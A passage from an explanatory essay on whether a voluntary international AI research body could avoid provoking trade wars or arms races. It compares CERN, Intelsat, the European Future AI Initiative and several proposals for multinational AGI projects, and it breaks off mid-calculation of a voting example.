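# Can an international AI research body be voluntary and still prevent a trade war or arms race?

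## What the question means and why it is hard

An international AI research body is an organisation that several states set up to study or build advanced artificial intelligence together. States already share laboratories for particle physics and nuclear fusion, and since 2023 some researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI. Their proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some also cover more advanced future AI, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

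One hope behind such a body is that states which develop AI together need not race each other for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, there is still time to prevent the race they fear.

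The question is hard because states that have not joined a body or agreement may benefit from its results without contributing, or build a rival. Members can discourage both by cutting non-members off from chips, models or markets, but that may start a trade war or make non-members speed up their own AI work. How much pressure a body needs to put on non-members depends on its purpose.

### What the body would do

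*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that an international institution might do for AI and sorts them into four model institutions.

| Institution | What it would do | Comparable existing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency |
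| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop leading AI systems and spread access to them | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the international nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and model access to make AI safer | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) |

The Commission and the Governance Organization would assess and regulate AI that others make. A research body looks more like the Safety Project or the Collaborative. It could do research, build frontier models, or be the only place where anyone may build them.

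An international body that only does research would require little from anyone. The Safety Project would hire engineers and safety researchers and get access to models through agreements with the companies that build them, while frontier development continued elsewhere. Access is the plan's weak point, because a researcher who can examine a model's internals may be able to copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and companies may refuse to take that risk.

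Building frontier models costs much more and affects the balance of power more directly. The Collaborative might contract with leading companies or develop systems itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that a technically strong and neutral coalition could ease a race by making it matter less when one state falls behind, though they admit the idea is speculative. Other states and companies could still build whatever they liked.

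Making the body the only permitted builder removes that freedom. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw any training run elsewhere above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). That limit is low, since Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much. The ban would therefore forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already completed. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to it.

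An international AI body's task affects how much it can do to prevent an arms race. Ho and colleagues rated eight possible tasks on whether each helps with "managing geopolitical risk factors". Safety research got a "no", while developing frontier AI and spreading access to it each got a "maybe". Only two tasks got a "yes": monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as models, data and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Their existing example of input control was export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology to certain countries. These ratings are one group's judgement, and the group does not justify each one. If they are roughly right, a safety research body would be the easiest to keep voluntary but would do the least about rivalry between states.

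### Three senses of "voluntary"

Participation is voluntary when a state decides freely whether to join. Whether it may leave freely and whether it may stay out without penalty are separate questions, and a design can allow one but not the other.

A body can make membership optional, leave outsiders alone, and still refuse to admit some of them. Ho and colleagues think that a Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to put AI to non-peaceful uses, or admit only those that accept stricter rules. A state that the members reject has not chosen to stay outside, and it may well see the body as a hostile alliance.

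Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty would not create a joint laboratory, but its exit rule shows how an agreement can formally let members leave while restricting what they can do afterwards. The coalition would take in as many countries as possible, and any of them could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it would have to disable its large clusters of AI chips or move them abroad to a place that the treaty's leading states approve. It would therefore lose the means to pursue superintelligence, which would probably be its reason for leaving. After it left, the remaining members could still resort to sabotage or military force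 if credible evidence showed that it was pursuing superintelligence.

A treaty without an exit clause is no easier to leave than one with an exit clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all parties consent. Even when a state uses an exit clause, others may reject its withdrawal, as happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

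Finke thinks governments will want a plausible way out before they sign, because their views on AI may change faster than their views on most subjects, and a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave before an outsider overtook it. The MIRI draft's twelve months' notice gives the remaining states time to make sure that the departing state takes no dangerous capability with it.

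Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium open to every nation and count on that openness to attract members. But members would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that did not sign. A state could refuse to join, but it would lose its own AI industry. Treaties in force contain milder versions of this penalty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows states to join late or withdraw, but Article 4 requires the parties to ban imports of those chemicals from any state outside the protocol.

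Not every disadvantage of staying out is a penalty. A state has little reason to complain if it can't use the machines in a laboratory it never helped pay for, but it has more reason if members stop selling it chips that it used to buy. A reasonable test is whether outsiders end up worse off than if nobody had founded the body. This leaves some hard cases, such as a body that buys a large part of the world's chips for its own use, which could leave outsiders short without banning anything.

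### Why trade and arms are hard to keep apart

In a trade war, states repeatedly retaliate against each other's tariffs, export bans or market closures with new restrictions of their own. An arms race here means a competition in which each state speeds up its AI development, military or general, because it fears the other's lead.

The definition of an arms race has to include civilian AI, because the same chips, data centres and models serve both commerce and armed forces. A government can refuse to sell missiles to a rival and still sell it wheat, but it cannot separate military from civilian AI as easily. Ho and colleagues observe that even a purely protective system, if it were good enough to defend the world against dangerous AI, would probably derive from a powerful general-purpose model that someone could misuse.

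In 2023 Ho and colleagues described the cloud computing industry and its chip supply chain as concentrated in a small number of countries. By then, three of these countries, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, had restricted sales to China of certain AI chips or the machines that make them. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that a large share of the world's advanced chips still comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

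Concentrated chip supply makes exclusion tempting, since a handful of governments can enforce it. It also makes exclusion more damaging to the excluded state, which loses both commercial income and military potential. That state can retaliate with trade measures while also building its own chip industry and spending heavily on a national AI programme, so one embargo could set off both a trade war and an arms race.

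A security dilemma exists when one state's precautions look like threats to another, so rivalry can grow without bad intentions. Suppose that several countries pool their AI research because they worry about accidents. An outsider sees its competitors combining their chips and best researchers behind a security fence, and it prepares for a threat. The members notice the preparations and conclude that they were right to combine. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern to be severe with AI: governments can count aircraft and missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, and existing tests are imprecise and often wrong. Each side therefore has to guess the other's strength, and a cautious government will guess high.

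### How the aims collide

If a body gives its members no privileges and publishes everything it learns about making AI safe for anyone to use, that knowledge is a public good. Nobody can easily be kept from using it, and one state's use leaves no less for the others. This tempts states to free ride, enjoying the benefits of others' cooperation without bearing the costs. Suppose, for illustration, that ten states could contribute and that every dollar spent brings 30 cents of benefit to each of them, whether it paid or not. Each dollar brings the ten states three dollars in total, but the state that spent it gets back only 30 cents. If each state counts only its own return, it waits for the others and the research does not happen. Ho and colleagues accept that safety research may be underfunded for this reason and see joint funding as a remedy, but states still need a reason to join the fund.

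Some governments would join despite the calculation, for influence or prestige, or because they fear the risks enough to contribute regardless of what others do. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, follow its standards because they think the standards serve them. Such motives would be less reliable if membership meant giving up a national lead in AI.

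The obvious remedy is to offer members a benefit that can be withheld from non-members, which economists call a club good. Ho and colleagues would publish safety findings for everyone but license commercially valuable inventions to members on easy terms. They also consider giving access to AI technology or computing power only to participants. They mention banning imports of AI from countries that the Governance Organization has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without aviation certification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes the same mix of joint laboratories, shared benefits and restrictions on trade in AI products with uncertified states.

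Each of these privileges denies something to outsiders, but some denials are far more serious than others. Paying full price for a licence is an irritation, while losing access to advanced chips could cripple a country's AI industry. Only a loss that serious seems likely to persuade a state that already has strong models to join. The privileges that might bring in a major power are therefore the ones it would most resent being denied if it stayed out.

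A state under that kind of pressure may give in and join, but it may also retaliate or start a rival project. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that states might sabotage one another's AI projects, or threaten to, to hold them back. They are writing about national projects, but an outsider could see a multinational one the same way. A rival that succeeded would also damage the body from within. Finke thinks that if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members, a member could probably claim lawfully that circumstances had changed so radically that it no longer had to stay.

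If every state joined, there would be no outsiders to provoke, but each additional state with access to a powerful model would create more chances for theft or misuse. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between inclusion and security. They propose broad membership in the ban on development outside the body, but would give few people access to the most advanced research. A state kept out of the laboratory would then have to trust those inside it, and might question the value of its membership. Starting with a small group of like-minded states and expanding later may not solve the problem either, since Ho and colleagues warn that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries afterwards.

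Whether a voluntary body can prevent a trade war or an arms race depends on three questions. Which states would join without being forced? If members shut out other states, would those states join, accept exclusion or retaliate? And would a joint body give its remaining rivals a reason to slow down or speed up?

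## The case for an open research partnership

A government is most likely to join a body voluntarily if membership brings something it wants and cannot afford alone. An open research partnership would offer its members shared computing power, leading researchers and research results. Members would keep selling chips and models to states that stayed out, so those states would have no embargo to retaliate against. Those states could also use whatever the partnership published. Supporters usually start with the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has worked roughly this way for seventy years.

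### How CERN works

After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments for a joint physics laboratory, and CERN was founded in 1954. Its main attraction is equipment that no member could afford alone. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build over a decade. CERN had 25 member states in May 2026, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics.

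CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's share of the costs on its average national income over three years, so richer states pay more. In 2026 the members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany owes 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia owes 0.2%, or about two million francs.

Each state has one vote on CERN's Council, whatever it pays. Most questions need a simple majority, while the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. Large contributors have more influence in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. For example, to recommend the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), the committee needed a majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions. Based on their 2026 contributions, Germany, the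 United Kingdom and France could not quite block such a recommendation together, but they could with almost any fourth state. The Council then decided by a majority of states, regardless of their contributions.

The convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A state that never pays can therefore use the results, but it cannot vote on which machines to build or which programmes to run. A state that joins late must contribute towards equipment that the others have already bought, and its payment reduces their bills. Waiting to see whether the project succeeds therefore saves a future member much less than it might expect, though a state that never joins still pays nothing.

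CERN admits new members only with the unanimous consent of existing ones, so a single government can keep an applicant out. Leaving is easier because a member can withdraw from a research programme by written notice after any minimum period, though it must take part in at least one core programme to remain a member. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983.

CERN has also excluded a state for political reasons. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended the observer status of Russia, which had never been a full member. Chatham House treats this as a strength, since it protected the laboratory from the actions of one state. It also means a state can lose its place at CERN for conduct unrelated to physics, and an AI laboratory would probably face demands for such exclusions more often. CERN has meanwhile supported Ukraine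 by excusing it from its entire 2026 contribution, and the member states are covering the gap in proportion to their own shares.

When funding is voluntary, a large contributor can stall a project by declining to pay. CERN hopes to build a larger accelerator at an estimated cost of about €16 billion. In 2024, the German research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected share of €4–5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. CERN's Council now aims to be ready to decide by 2028. A project trying to keep up with AI companies could not wait that long, though particle physics can.

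### What carries over to AI

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called for a "CERN for AI" in 2017. He thought that university laboratories were too small, and companies too commercial, for the basic research that AI needed. Others have since used the name for different proposals, including laboratories that would study other people's AI and laboratories that would build their own. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, wanted a controlled setting for safety research, free of the profit motive. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, described a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has developed the idea into institutional designs for Europe.

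Chatham House considers much of CERN's model worth copying. Like particle physics, AI research needs expensive shared equipment, and data centres should be quicker to build than a collider because their parts are modular, if the laboratory can get scarce chips. Treaty status and direct funding from many governments give CERN more protection from political pressure than a national laboratory could expect. A similar AI body could supply things that companies have little commercial reason to provide, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for measuring harmful bias. It could also let researchers in countries with few chips take part.

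The biggest difference is that CERN owns the collider its physicists need, whereas companies own the most capable AI models. A safety laboratory would depend on those companies for details of model design and training data that they prefer to keep private. Chatham House worries that the laboratory would learn of new developments late, which might make it less attractive to good researchers, and that big technology firms might come to dominate it. Moving safety researchers out of the companies could even leave fewer people watching the riskiest work closely. A mix of member states like CERN's would offer some protection against commercial capture, but it would not by itself make a company open its models.

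Commercial interests and secrecy also make an open partnership difficult. CERN can publish a measurement of the Higgs boson without anyone losing a sale, but a laboratory that published an advanced AI model would give away a product its members could have sold. Companies would still worry that outside researchers might copy their models, and Chatham House points out that a copied model could spread before anyone has finished testing it.

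CERN's ban on military work would also work poorly for an AI laboratory. CERN's members can keep it by choosing what to study. An AI laboratory could refuse military contracts, but armies could still use any general-purpose model the laboratory published. Chatham House adds that most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which makes a new international body harder to found now than CERN was in the 1950s. It suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, may be among the better models for some of AI's problems.

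The more an AI laboratory offers its members, the less of CERN's openness it can probably keep. Safety tests and basic research are fairly easy to share with everyone, but governments are unlikely to spend billions on them. They might spend that much on a frontier model, but they would then want to decide who could use it.

### The plan for "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes building frontier models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo in November. Its 29 authors include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The memo addresses what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with considerable research talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

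The memo does not list these countries, but one comparison uses the G7 without the United States: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. In October 2025 those six together had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That was about 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. China had the equivalent of 231,000.

Abecassis and colleagues call a partnership the only viable way for such countries to get frontier models while preserving their sovereignty at a manageable cost. In their view, if these countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. If each country instead backed a national champion (a domestic company with state support), each champion would have to duplicate the others'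 costly equipment.

The economic case for sharing the cost of training a model is strong, because that cost is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty. The cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. Seven equal partners would each pay $400 million.

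The memo estimates that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster (a large group of chips working together) from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures extend past growth of 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times a year for clusters. They may well be too low. The training figures leave out researchers' pay, and leading companies may carry out several such projects a year. The memo also notes that the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, well above the memo's projection of $1.1 billion for that year. At the memo's growth rate, the cost of a leading run would rise almost sixfold during two years of negotiations over a partnership.

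For computing power, Abecassis and colleagues look mainly to Europe. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer is already running, with 24,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work). They also expected five EU "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, to deliver over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* describes a later plan for four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000, or 220,000 to 600,000 in total. The European Commission will choose the winning bids only by early 2027, so the original schedule now looks unrealistic.

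Much of this equipment would come from the United States. The German broadcaster DW reports that the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply the gigafactory projects. The memo's plan explicitly assumes continued access to such chips. A partnership meant to reduce dependence on American models would still depend on American hardware, perhaps for many years.

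The claim about talent is weaker than it first appears. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many such people with good salaries, frontier-scale equipment and a responsible mission. They cite Meta as a company that seems to have struggled, despite plentiful chips, because it had too few leading researchers. Meta's example supports the view that talent matters, but it does not show that researchers would move.

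They don't expect to match American spending, so they would concentrate on promising new methods and on reliable models for industries that need to trust their tools. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. These examples are encouraging about cost, but they are weaker evidence that a multinational project could do the same, because both are single companies and a multinational project would also have to keep several governments in agreement. To address this, the memo proposes letting appointed managers run the project quickly under the members' oversight.

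One objection to building a new model is that countries can already use free ones, whose developers have published the weights. The memo accepts that some of these trail the best closed models by only about three months in some abilities. It replies that licences can restrict military and commercial uses, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing models once they become dangerous enough. It also argues that countries which always follow lose income to those that lead. Much of this depends on events that have not happened yet. If strong free models keep appearing, the case for a partnership is as insurance against losing them, which is still a respectable reason but justifies a smaller budget.

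CERN's founders renounced military work and promised to publish their results, whereas governments joining this partnership would be paying for an advantage. Members would probably license the models and keep some of the methods secret, because AI companies protect their work mainly through trade secrets. Licensing rights might grow with each state's contribution. Domestic companies would get cheap, guaranteed access, and the memo lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits.

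Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the investment would not be wasted if it fell short of the frontier. Members would still have new data centres, better datasets and a larger pool of experts. That seems right, although a state could get many of those things from a much cheaper project.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a cheaper project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris with the support of the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. It would take on research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities, close to the gap Marcus identified in 2017.

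The laboratory does not exist yet. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, the states are preparing to pool their computing capacity through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together. The laboratory would be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states may join the consortium, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

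Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. Libnanews reports that this includes computing time and engineering help as well as cash, and that the launch announcement does not break down the total. The seven states are considering providing a further 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. The Élysée says they are "planning" to do so, while Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish report, describe the contribution as still under study.

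A hundred million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night, or a little under half of Jupiter's GPUs. The table compares the initiative with other projects, using the memo's figures for leading companies.

| Project | Resources |
|---|---|
| EFAI | Over €1 billion to start, including €800 million from companies over five years |
| CERN | 1.23 billion Swiss francs from its members in 2026 alone |
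| EU gigafactories | Up to €30 billion of public and private money |
| One leading training run in 2026 | $1.1 billion (projected) |
| One leading computing cluster in 2026 | $5.7 billion (projected) |
| OpenAI's Stargate data centre project | Over $100 billion a year (announced) |

The private pledge works out at €160 million a year, and Stargate's announced budget is hundreds of times larger. EFAI's opening resources would pay for roughly one leading training run, with nothing left for researchers or failed experiments. Even the gigafactory budget is only a twentieth of what the large US technology companies spend, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

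The computing time is more useful than that comparison suggests. If each GPU performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100, a year's allowance would come to about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 35 times what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A training run using one-hundredth of the allowance would exceed the limit in Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, so EFAI's members could not sign up to that plan without accepting tight restrictions on their new laboratory.

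But the hours may not all be usable for one large experiment, because a training run needs thousands of processors working together. Libnanews reports that the founders have not yet said which sites will provide the time or how they will divide it among states. Abecassis and colleagues think methods for training one model across several data centres could help, though they accept that concentrated computing power still performs better.

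EFAI is perhaps better understood as a bet on different science than as an underfunded frontier company. Its planned subjects include models that predict the effects of actions in the physical world, new learning methods, and tools for scientific discovery. A modest laboratory could make an important advance in one of these areas. But if the advance needed a multibillion-euro training run to become useful, the seven states would have to find much more money or watch a richer company use their published work.

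The EU already had a looser arrangement for sharing AI resources. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) describes a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing power, data and training for scientists. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that its supporters in October 2026 included Mistral, Nvidia and Google DeepMind. American companies evidently see no contradiction between selling to Europe and helping its public research, at least while that research poses little threat to their business.

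### A partner or another competitor?

The language at the launch summit was not especially cooperative. On the same day, eight companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, made separate pledges to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that the companies had joined forces to "win the AI race". According to Income Magazine's Romanian report *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*, President Macron said Europeans could win this race and wanted to. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous.

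Those remarks concerned the whole European effort, and politicians naturally present a new laboratory as a victory, but EFAI has similar motives. Its founders want to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, and Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the next breakthroughs in AI should be made in Europe as well as used there. The Oxford Martin memo goes further and promises members a stronger position "relative to frontier states and non-participating countries". Officials in Washington or Beijing could reasonably see such plans as creating another competitor.

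Supporters can fairly reply that wanting to avoid dependence is different from wanting to dominate. Abecassis and colleagues say their partnership would not need to lead the field to be worthwhile. They think it could stop the United States or China from writing the rules for AI on its own. If it attracted researchers by being more careful, other developers might have to become more careful too to keep their staff. They also expect a partnership to share its technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding it. This last argument is plausible but uncertain, because members who disagree about whom to exclude could still agree that paying members should come first.

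Outsiders would lose fairly little under the plan. American companies might lose some customers and staff, and the American and Chinese governments would lose some bargaining power, but all of them could still buy chips, sell models and do research as before. Such losses are ordinary commercial competition, and they give other governments much less reason to impose tariffs or bans than an embargo would. The main danger of a trade dispute is that Washington could see the partnership as a rival and restrict chip sales to it. The members would then have a grievance of their own and might retaliate.

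An arms race is harder to rule out. Neither the United States nor China belongs to EFAI or counts as a bridge power, so neither would promise the partnership anything. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. As long as the partnership stayed well behind the frontier, both countries could ignore it. If it caught up, they might develop AI faster in response, although a third strong developer might reduce what either could gain by winning the race. A partnership that worked on military uses or kept its best methods secret would give them more cause for alarm than one that published its work.

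EFAI's founders still have to choose between those approaches. They have promised open science and also hope to create new European companies from the results. They have not decided which licences the laboratory will use to release its findings, models and model weights. Those licences will determine how much a university or company outside the project can reuse, and whether a government that stays out has much to gain from EFAI's success.

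## The case for a consortium owned through shares

The bridge-power partnership and EFAI both leave out the United States, which could build frontier AI without them. A body that included it would have to make joining worthwhile for it and still give the smaller partners a real say. The body could try to do this by selling shares. Each state would invest money in return for profits and votes, so it would join because it owned part of the result. The United States accepted an arrangement of this kind for communications satellites in 1964.

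### How Intelsat shared control

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its first members were the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies how societies might manage the arrival of very advanced AI.

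The United States did not need its partners' money or technology. Congress had set up a company called COMSAT in 1962 to create a global satellite system with other nations, and COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed. No ally had put much pressure on Washington to share control. But the government was losing the space race and wanted a quick success, and it hoped to win influence in developing countries. If it had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private network for rich countries only. A network that Washington imposed alone would have been poor propaganda. Washington also needed other countries' cooperation, because each country that used the network had to build a ground station or let Americans build one.

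Members of Intelsat put up capital and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received a profit on their investment and free access to technical data. Their companies got contracts in proportion to the investment if they were competitive on price and quality. A country's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The formula also counted long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share further.

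Forethought puts the United States' initial share at 60.1% of the votes, while the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified intelligence memorandum, puts it at 61%. As later members joined, each founder's share shrank in proportion, but the later members could take at most 17% in total. The United States was supposed to keep at least 50.5%. The CIA's figure fits that guarantee better, because losing 17% of its share would have left the United States with 50.6% if it started at 61%, but only 49.9% if it started at 60.1%.

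Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least one European state. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

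Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had obtained a quick agreement by promising to renegotiate later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, gradually lost that role.

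The allies had accepted a small share because they had no better option. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. They also expected the American lead to shrink, which made the promise of later talks valuable. The comparison with AI is perhaps weakest on this last point. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grows over time, Washington may be less willing to give up influence later.

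### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records a June 1964 meeting at which American officials explained their plan to a Soviet delegation. The Soviets asked why votes should depend on telephone calls when satellites would also carry television. They complained that after six months the members could impose harsh terms on new applicants. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

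According to the CIA, the Soviet Union would have received 0.5% of the votes in Intelsat. Moscow also objected to the aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own satellites. Its third complaint was that Intelsat accepted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, which kept out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and communist China.

The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, in 1967, and its members signed the founding agreement in November 1971. Each member had one vote, but the CIA expected this equality to mean little because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. By May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and no operational satellites, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven operational satellites.

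Intelsat and its Soviet-led rival, Intersputnik, coexisted without much trouble. Washington and Moscow agreed to run their emergency hotline over both American-backed and Soviet satellites. A fairer voting formula might not have brought the Soviet Union into Intelsat because, as Forethought points out, most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. Still, Intelsat attracted states that could not build their own satellite network but not the Soviet Union, which could. This did little damage because Intersputnik remained small. A Chinese rival to an AI consortium would be far more serious, given China's existing computing power.

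### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill adapts this history to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The organisation he proposes would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He defines AGI more strictly than some authors do, since it must also work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the main idea is to give allies real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run everything else.

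There would be nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he assumes that the United States would refuse. He also leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to improve the chances that China will join. China, Taiwan, other states and large companies could buy shares later.

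| Shareholder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All states in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Not clearly stated |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | States only |

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants a lead that large so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Members would need the organisation's permission to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to let it check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the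 one in Hausenloy and colleagues' plan. EFAI could spend a full year of its planned computing time on one model and stay well below MacAskill's limit.

Votes would not protect the allies if the United States seized the data centres once it had AGI. Half of the computing power would therefore be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

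Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing for this. With nine founders, the project could hide the decryption key in the equation of a curve, a polynomial of degree five, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five are compatible with every possible key. The method protects stored copies well, but it would do less to protect a model already running in an American data centre, because a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run.

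The kill switches are more likely to deter a takeover, but MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept them. He proposes a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A government that broke the agreement would then still have its own working chips.

### How a vote would work

The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could make routine decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's aims, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

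Suppose that the United States wants to deploy a new model and some of its allies want more tests. For simplicity, assume that governments have bought all the shares on sale, every share carries a vote, and the eight allies divide their 15% equally. Each ally then has just under 1.9% of the votes. The United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points.

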